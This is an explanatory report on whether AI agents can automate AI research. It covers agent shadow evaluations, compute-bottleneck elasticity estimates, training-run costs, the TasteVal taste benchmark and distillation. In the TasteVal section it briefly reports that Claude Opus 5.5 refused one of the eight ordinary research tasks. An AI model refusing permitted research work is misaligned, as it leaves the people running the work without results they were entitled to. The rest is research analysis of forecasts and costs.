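Much research lacks a clear score like NanoGPT's. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the main question of a still-unpublished paper, then asked some of that paper's authors to review the agent's version. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

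Kirgis and colleagues used two papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. For each paper, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 in API credits and a separate budget for chips. Reviewers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One agent used just over a third of its API credits and the other about 40%, though both could see their balance and had instructions encouraging them to use it. They mostly handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing a group of rented machines that kept crashing. Their main difficulty was deciding what to do. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on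 in the same direction.

A larger budget would therefore probably not have saved these papers, since the agents ran out of promising lines of work before they ran out of money. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A more basic uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score. If most of it is improving known scores, cheap agents could speed it up greatly even if they never write a good paper.

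People may not have better judgement than AI for long, either. The OpenAI staff interviewed for the November report said that the main ideas they described behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. They said that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

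## Whether experiments limit automated research

An idea about pretraining has to be tested on chips, whether it came from a person or from Codex. If chips for testing are scarce, a company with a million automated researchers might not progress much faster than one with a few thousand human researchers.

### What companies spend on exploration

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs for models OpenAI released. The rest paid for test runs, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

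The $5 billion comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors. These listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion for 2024. It calculated the cost of GPT-4.5's final run from estimates of the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly rent, and used estimated FLOP for the other models. For GPT-4.5, combining all the high estimates gives a cost nine times that from combining all the low ones.

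The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these figures with the estimated cost of training the models each company released.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
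| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

To turn FLOP into dollars, they used the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. They assumed 15–35% for pretraining and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 25% and $2, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips, which peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would take 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million.

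Much of MiniMax's share depends on Hailuo 02, a video model that cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%, a slight underestimate because the spending total still includes research on Hailuo.

These shares measure spending, not FLOP. Final runs keep chips busy, while experiments leave them idle during debugging, failed jobs and gaps between runs. If OpenAI's final runs got twice as many FLOP per dollar as its other R&D work, their 9.6% share of spending would account for 17.5% of the FLOP.

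Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend less on exploration and a larger share on final training runs, because they can learn from others what works. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Companies spend heavily on exploratory experiments, possibly because they can't tell in advance which ones are worth running. Better researchers might need far fewer, so the high spending doesn't prove that exploration is a bottleneck.

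### The bottleneck argument

In machine learning, nobody can work out from theory alone which training method will do best, so researchers have to test the candidates. A million automated researchers could plan each experiment with great care, but past some point they would need more chips to learn more. As the easy ideas run out, each new one takes more experiments to find.

Economists would describe this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

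*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is experimental compute and *L* is research labour, human and AI together. All three are scaled to equal 1 today. The weight α measures how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits output however much of the other is added, just as a single oven limits a bakery's output however many bakers it hires.

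Suppose labour grows 100-fold, compute stays fixed, and the two have equal weight. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and

*Y* = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98,

so a hundred times the labour doesn't quite double the pace. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and

*Y* = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30.

The table gives the pace for these and some intermediate values, as a multiple of today's.

| σ | ρ | 100 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
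|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 316 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 25,000 | None |

Sceptics have used this formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress from better software on a fixed stock of chips. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reconstructs their argument before criticising it. The sceptics borrow an elasticity of about 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing. If AI research works the same way, even unlimited labour would speed it up less than sixfold, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find. Estimates from across the economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which limits the speed-up to a factor of between roughly 2 and 100.

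### Two answers from the same data

Estimates of σ from manufacturing may not apply to AI companies, so it would be better to estimate it for AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to do this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data run from 2014 to 2024, but two of the companies are young, so there are only 27 yearly observations.

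Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests compute can substitute for people. Whitfill and Wu used this reasoning to estimate σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes.

A convincing test of a new idea may have to get bigger as models do, so they then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest training runs. This number is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

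The same history can support both answers, depending on whether we measure compute or experiments. Suppose a company's staff and wages stay the same, the price of compute falls by a factor of 10, and the company spends 5 times as much on research compute. It gets 50 times as much compute. Since the quantity grew much more than the price fell, compute looks like a substitute for labour, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 1.7. But if a frontier experiment now takes 100 times as much compute as before, each one costs 10 times as much, and the company can afford only half as many. The number of experiments fell much less than their price rose, which suggests that the company couldn't easily replace them with staff, and σ comes out at about 0.3.

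The disagreement depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the models. Whitfill and Wu cannot settle this. They point out that if raw compute were the right measure, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed σ. It did, which is evidence against the higher estimate, though the lower estimate rests on worse data.

Research compute is the weakest part of the data. No company publishes yearly figures for it, so Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Under that assumption, each company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year. The compute figures therefore drop out of the lower estimate, which depends entirely on how headcount moved with prices. Headcount at a fast-growing company also changes for many other reasons,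 and the headcount figures don't separate researchers from sales staff.

The ratio also looks doubtful. Whitfill and Wu took training compute from a database of named models. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's other R&D compute in 2024 cost about nine times as much as the final runs for such models, not a third as much. An error in the ratio would affect σ only if it changed over the years.

Many of the wages were filled in from job adverts and salary websites, and the chips each company used were guesses. Most of the checks left the two estimates on opposite sides of 1. But calculating compute prices in another way lowered the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range where compute and labour are complements.

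### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Davidson thinks there are more ways to work around a shortage of compute in AI research than a shortage of machines in manufacturing. Some of his arguments are stronger than others.

He objects to applying the manufacturing estimates at all, because they mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and an intelligence explosion would raise it by many orders of magnitude. He is right that nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range. But this makes the forecast less certain but no more favourable, because the true curve could flatten sooner than the formula predicts.

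He also notes that elasticities tend to be higher over long periods, since firms eventually find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days, but they might need experiments to find out which reorganisation works, and those experiments would take no less time than before.

A better reply is that the economic estimates account for more workers but not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would go if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. Their median guess was six times, which already exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 without assuming any superhuman talent. None of them has seen such a situation, but it would be surprising if talent made little difference to what a company learns from its chips.

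Experiments can also come to need less compute. If training and inference both become twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice as many experiments at a given level of capability and twice as much AI labour. In the example with σ at 0.5, this would raise the pace from 1.98 to 3.96. That is above the old ceiling of 2 because both inputs grow, whereas the sceptics assumed that one stays fixed.

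The sceptics can answer that the experiments that matter are those near the frontier, which grow in size as fast as the chips allow. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it once could, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a good point against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. However, the leading companies may have taken a larger share of the world's chips. The number of researchers also grew over the same period, which may have hidden the effect of running fewer experiments.

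To judge how high a ceiling is believable, Davidson lists what unlimited labour could do with today's chips, such as running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early, designing better ones and optimising all the code. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, labour could grow by a factor of about 100,000 before the exact value of ρ made a big difference.

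This judgement rests on his reasoning and conversations with researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe the ceiling is low. It also depends on giving compute and labour equal weight. In the CES formula, α equals compute's share of research costs at the starting point, and frontier companies probably spend more on research compute than on researchers. If α were two thirds, ρ = −0.2 would give a ceiling of 7.6 instead of 32.

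Davidson's last reply is that CES treats research as limited by its weakest part, but developers need only one route to better AI that avoids large experiments. Better scaffolds are one possible route, though their gains have been limited so far. Better training data might produce larger gains.

Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks, defined as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year on the same hardware. He calls the numbers very tentative, which is appropriate because they depend heavily on ρ and α.

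### Gains that appear only at large scale

Several of these replies depend on the assumption that small experiments are good predictors of the results of large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

Earlier research had found that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of this gain by training small language models and removing modern features, such as newer activation functions and optimisers, to measure how much each contributed. Most features less than doubled efficiency. Going from an LSTM, the standard design before 2017, to a modern transformer made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for improvements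 they hadn't tested, such as better data, they estimated a total gain of less than 100 times.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help more at larger scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, the transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, but only 1/29 to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated that switching to early transformers produced a 352-fold gain. "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers split compute between model size and training data, added a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the progress they could account for.

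Good ideas are harder to find when their advantage depends on the amount of compute used. A new method might match the standard one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, with its relative performance doubling for every tenfold increase in compute. In a test at 10¹⁷ FLOP it would look half as good as the standard method, and a sensible researcher would drop it. At 10²⁴ FLOP it would be 64 times as good. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up too easily after weak tests, but even a well-run small test could mislead them about this kind of idea.

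Researchers can get around this by testing at several small sizes and following the trend. Gundlach and colleagues did so with models of up to only 29 million weights, and the transformer's growing advantage was still clear. But trends from small models can also be wrong. Chinchilla scaling replaced an earlier rule that was wrong partly because its developers had used models that were too small.

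The finding also weakens Davidson's argument from history. Algorithms may have kept improving despite fewer near-frontier experiments because training runs kept growing and each larger run gained more from the transformer. On a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would stop. Gundlach and colleagues therefore warn that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress too.

It is unclear how far the study's findings apply to 2026. Its large-scale figures are extrapolations over several orders of magnitude and are sensitive to how LSTMs scale. The study also covers only pretraining up to 2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and most recent work on training data.

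### How well AI chooses experiments

Davidson's hope that smarter researchers would need fewer experiments is now partly testable. Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the part of taste that comes after choosing a problem in *TasteVal*.

The study uses eight AI research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports back. The model then decides what to try next. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, did the tasks with the same coding agent and the same time limits.

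Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much chip time a model and a human expert need to reach the same score. If the expert uses 40 hours of chip time and the model uses 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Against the best human attempt on each task, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for the experts.

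If this carried over to a company's own research, it would have the same effect as adding chips. *K* in the CES formula would rise from 1 to 2.3, and every ceiling in the table would rise by the same factor. The bottleneck would remain, but with σ at 0.5, the ceiling would be 4.6 instead of 2.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that, but their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ because scores improve slowly late in an attempt, so a model that finishes only a little ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. The hours saved are valuable to a company short of chips, but they don't show that models are reaching far better results than humans.

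Jaffe and Sherburn also put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which better taste can speed up AI progress by itself. The share of simulations with runaway growth from taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste at frontier companies improves as fast as it does on the study's tasks, and that the ability to choose problems keeps up.

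There are good reasons to doubt both assumptions. Each task came with a quick, accurate score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts in the comparison could see their scores. The tasks also fit on one chip, so they can't show whether a model would choose well among experiments that each need thousands of chips.

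Eight tasks are a small sample, and the multipliers often differed between tasks by orders of magnitude, so the interval is wide. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so its result covers only seven. The human benchmark is the best of a few attempts on each task, which is a lower standard than the best result if all 24 experts had attempted every task.

Originality doesn't explain why the models won. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model label 540 of the submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, so a 40-hour task on one chip may not require much invention. The models were worse than the best people at recognising noise. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

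One part of the study is evidence on whether more thinking can substitute for more computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Under this requirement, the model wrote down predictions and criteria for stopping bad runs, and read more of the literature. Its compute efficiency rose by an estimated factor of 1.38, but the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no gain.

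Total costs rose by 53%, or very roughly $140 an attempt. At that rate, the extra inference would save about 11 hours of chip time, worth $28, so on a single H100 it would cost more than it saved. But the cost of inference doesn't depend on how many chips the experiment uses. If the same inference saved 11 hours on 1,000 chips, the savings would be worth about $28,000. Extra inference could therefore save the most money on large experiments, provided that models can judge them as well as they judge small ones.

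Predicting results would save even more, since researchers could skip experiments whose outcomes they already knew. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, given the earlier results from the same attempt. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random noise. If the current trend continues, the best models will close 90% of that gap by October 2030.

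Progress can also be slow when chips are plentiful, because some experiments depend on the results of others. Every TasteVal attempt ran one experiment at a time, and a larger cluster would have allowed more experiments per round but no more rounds of learning. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, treats the difficulty of dividing up research, including duplicated work, as a separate limit that might remain even if both chips and researchers doubled.

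### Testing the argument directly

Company records can't determine σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, because staff, chips, wages and model sizes all grew together. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials instead. A simple version would give similar researchers, human or AI, randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. Varying the amount of labour as well would show whether more labour can make up for less compute, over a much wider range than any factory has tried.

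Such a trial needn't be expensive at small scale. If attempts cost $282 each on average, as they did for Opus 5.5, 100 attempts at each of four budgets would cost about $113,000. A second kind of trial would take the ideas that succeeded at small scale and retest them at larger and larger scales to see how many still help. Its cost would rise quickly because the last retest would be a frontier training run, which only a handful of companies can afford.

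## What it costs to train a new model generation

A new model needs more than the frontier training run that only a handful of companies can afford. Before pretraining, developers collect and filter trillions of tokens of text. Post-training needs different data, such as worked examples to imitate and tasks with checkable answers for reinforcement learning. Throughout, developers evaluate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) to see whether training is going well and to decide which copy to keep.

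A developer can skip most of this by starting from a base model it has already pretrained. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's early o-series reasoning models each took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for their base models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For other updates to GPT-4o, such as its image generator, it assumes 1% to 100%. Developers may reuse a base model for a long time. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a LessWrong forum post, suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 shares its pretraining with Opus 4.0, though this is a guess.

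### From FLOP to dollars

The cost of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP a chip performs in an hour, multiplied by the hourly price of a chip. Denain and Wu applied this formula to MiniMax and Z.ai, and it works for a run of any size. For example, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP might use chips that peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, with 35% utilisation and a price of $2 an hour. Each chip would perform about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the run would take about 800 million chip-hours and cost $1.6 billion. It would last about 334 days on 100,000 chips or 111 days on 300,000.

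A run of this size is plausible. GPT-5's pretraining would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP if OpenAI had kept making each GPT model about 100 times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates the computing capacity of the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100s. At the same utilisation, the whole site could finish the run in about 22 days.

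The $1.6 billion estimate depends heavily on the inputs. At 15% utilisation, the low end of Denain and Wu's range, the same run costs $3.7 billion. Using 8-bit arithmetic raises the chip's peak speed by about half and, if utilisation stays the same, lowers the cost to just over $1 billion. The $2 price may also be out of date. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* reports that spot prices for compute have risen more than 40% from their February low. A 40% rise would increase the cost of the run to $2.2 billion.

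Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Pretraining text already exists, so a chip can process many tokens at once, whereas in reinforcement learning the model must first write its attempts one token at a time. While it writes, the chips lose as much time waiting for data from memory as they do in any other inference. Chips may also sit idle while the longest attempts finish or while a program tests the model's code. Denain and Wu put utilisation for reinforcement learning at 5–20% in their main text but at 1–10% in their appendix.

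Low utilisation makes further training more expensive. Suppose a developer has finished the 10²⁷ FLOP pretraining run and continues with reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation. The reinforcement learning costs $56 million if it takes 1% as many FLOP as pretraining, and $1.7 billion, slightly more than pretraining cost, if it takes 30% as many.

### What frontier models have cost

As of mid-2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was still the one for xAI's 2025 model, Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost around $500 million. The formula gives $800 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilisation, so estimates of this kind can differ by a factor of 1.5 or more.

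Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. These assumptions imply a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Smaller models cost much less. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025). Epoch AI also gives compute estimates for two successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but labels these estimates speculative.

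| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | No estimate used | $130 million to $1.2 billion |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $500 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $240 million, by the formula |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 × 10²⁵ | $80 million, by the formula |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Under 10²⁶ | A few tens of millions |

None of these models dates from 2026, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough guess at this year's costs. The company spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use of Claude in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is already more than the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI gives for Anthropic's R&D compute in all of 2025. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much goes to final training runs. If their share were the same as at OpenAI, MiniMax and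 Z.ai (9.6% to 22.6%), the final runs in those six months would have cost a total of $570 million to $1.3 billion. The true share may be lower, because the $5.93 billion includes the agents that Anthropic's staff use.

According to Epoch AI's trend figures, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. Better chips explain most of the difference, since a dollar buys about 49% more performance each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if training compute kept growing at this rate until 2030, the largest models could use about 3,000 times as much as today's. At 3.5-fold annual growth, a training run that costs $500 million would cost more than $260 billion five years later.

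Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives a lower figure for compute growth, 3.5-fold a year, by multiplying annual growth in spending (2.6-fold) by annual growth in FLOP per dollar (1.35-fold). Longer training runs could account for the gap. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which would raise the 3.5-fold figure to 4.9-fold.

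The cost of the most expensive training runs seems to have grown more slowly in recent years. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to track the record cost of a training run and finds that it rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would have produced a more than fortyfold rise over three years. Developers have probably held back from the largest runs they could afford, and have probably also stopped disclosing enough for anyone to estimate what their largest runs cost.

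### How long a run should last

Runs can't keep getting longer, because a long run commits the developer to old methods. A run that has to finish on a fixed date, and that lasts *d* years, uses the algorithms and chips available *d* years before that date. If these improve at a continuous rate *g*, the run's effective compute is proportional to

*d* × e^(−*gd*),

which is largest when *d* = 1/*g*.

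Epoch AI's central estimates are that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and hardware gives 1.35 times as much compute per dollar. That makes *g* equal to ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the best length for a training run 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

By this standard, the 334-day run on 100,000 chips is too long. The developer would do better to start later with at least 128,000 chips. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best run length would fall to 5.7 months, so developers would need larger clusters as well as quicker decisions when research speeds up.

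The calculation assumes that progress is smooth and that a developer can't change the method once training has begun. Epoch AI notes that developers can add new chips partway through a run with some engineering effort. A developer who could also add new algorithms would have less reason to stop the run.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

A new generation doesn't require a larger training run. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to a change in what post-training could do.

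Until late 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then new reinforcement learning methods produced "reasoning models", which write out long chains of thought before they answer. With these methods, tripling the post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling the pretraining compute, and cost far less. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get an equivalent model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

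OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and built an even better model. But each post-training test takes more compute on a bigger model, because the model has to attempt every task, and people need time to design good training tasks. Competitors, especially Anthropic, were ahead in coding. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, so this is an outside reconstruction, but it fits the timing of the two releases.

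The smaller final run didn't make the generation cheaper overall. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute would rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI seems to have spent much of what it saved on the final run on the experiments that made a smaller run possible.

A company can't keep scaling up reasoning training indefinitely without greatly increasing its total training compute. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and tripling it again would double total training compute. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

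### The falling cost of a fixed level of capability

The cost of reaching any given level of capability is falling, even as the most expensive training runs cost more. Estimates of how fast it is falling vary with what researchers hold fixed and the scale at which they measure.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP | About 1.35× |
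| Gundlach and colleagues | Large runs, counting only gains they could explain | About 2.25× |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Predicting text as well as GPT-2 | 2.5× |
| Epoch AI | Language models in general | 3× (range 2× to 6×) |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | Overall capability | 4.5× |
| Chan and colleagues | Benchmark scores | 6.3× |

Estimates based on text prediction tend to be lower than those based on what models can do. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* suggests this is because companies have shifted effort from pretraining towards reinforcement learning and better data, which improve a model's usefulness more than its text prediction. Its guess for text prediction alone is somewhat below 3-fold a year.

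The low figure for small runs comes from the scale effects described earlier. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have raised efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips. At the scale of 2023's largest runs, the gains they can account for multiply to 3,360-fold. They also find that progress came in bursts, with rare changes of architecture separated by long periods of small refinements, so an average of 3-fold a year does not predict how much a developer will gain in the next six months.

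Nobody has yet settled how much the rate of algorithmic progress depends on scale for recent models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress both as the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed capability and as the rise in capability at fixed compute. Its data include too few starting models across several orders of magnitude of compute to test whether the rate depends on scale.

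Cheaper hardware compounds the savings from better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and a dollar buys 49% more hardware performance, the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 4.5 a year. A developer could match the $1.6 billion run for about $360 million after one year and $80 million after two. If efficiency instead rose 2-fold or 6-fold a year, the cost after two years would be $180 million or $20 million, respectively.

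An AI system that was barely affordable to train can soon become cheap to reproduce, but the next system, which a self-improvement loop needs, remains expensive. The two trends also depend on each other, because many of the cheaper methods come from the large training runs and the experiments before them.

### Turning inference into a cheaper model

AI companies use "distillation" loosely to mean training one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher). The teacher can be slow and expensive to run because it writes each piece of text only once.

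Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of ten, and a program can tell which attempt is right. The developer pays for about ten attempts to get each correct answer, then trains a model on the correct answers. If the trained model solves such problems the first time, later users need one attempt instead of ten. The model that generates the answers and the model trained on them can start out as the same model, in which case the extra inference leads to a permanent improvement in that model. Without a reliable check, the trained model also learns the mistakes of the model that generated the answers.

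The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 takes only around 4 billion tokens. The paper also lists scores for R1 and for four Qwen models trained on R1's outputs. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains hard science questions. The figures in the second column are based on the rule of 2 FLOP per active weight.

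| Model | FLOP per token written | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | 64 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 28 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 14 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

For the 14-billion-weight student, R1 uses about 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate the 4 billion training tokens, and one pass of training on them takes 3.4 × 10²⁰. The total is about one six-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for training R1. The student then uses 46 billion fewer FLOP per token than R1, so by the break-even formula given earlier, distillation saves compute overall once the student has generated about 14 billion tokens. A company that runs thousands of agents would pass that point quickly, if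 the student is good enough for the work.

Whether a distilled model is good enough depends on the task. The smallest model distilled from R1 keeps most of R1's score on MATH but loses nearly two thirds of it on AIME. Distilled models also tend to do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, and developers may tune them to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of skills, but it would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation.

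The small bill also excludes most of the student's cost, which came from pretraining the Qwen models and training R1, the teacher. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute for a larger model that generated its data. A company pricing its next student can exclude that compute because it has already paid for the teacher. But excluding it from an estimate of how fast the cost of capability is falling makes progress look faster than it is.

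A student model also needs a teacher model that can already do the tasks, even if only after many attempts. Companies that want to surpass the best existing model still have to run their own reinforcement learning.

### Agents that post-train a model

AI agents can now run a whole post-training project, and on very small models this is cheap enough to serve as a benchmark. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), agents with a fixed budget post-trained four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights. Their version of Qwen3-1.7B came close to the official version's score of 68.9% on writing code. Their version of another base model averaged 35.66 across a set of skills, compared with 31.91 for the next best automated system.

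In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon used a larger model, a Nvidia Nemotron with 30 billion weights. They wrote a working training recipe, then left agents to improve it over four rounds without human help. In each round, eight identical agents edited the recipe and its data, launched training jobs, fixed failures and evaluated the results. One of the eight kept to the standard recipe to show how much scores varied by chance. Another agent then read all the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round.

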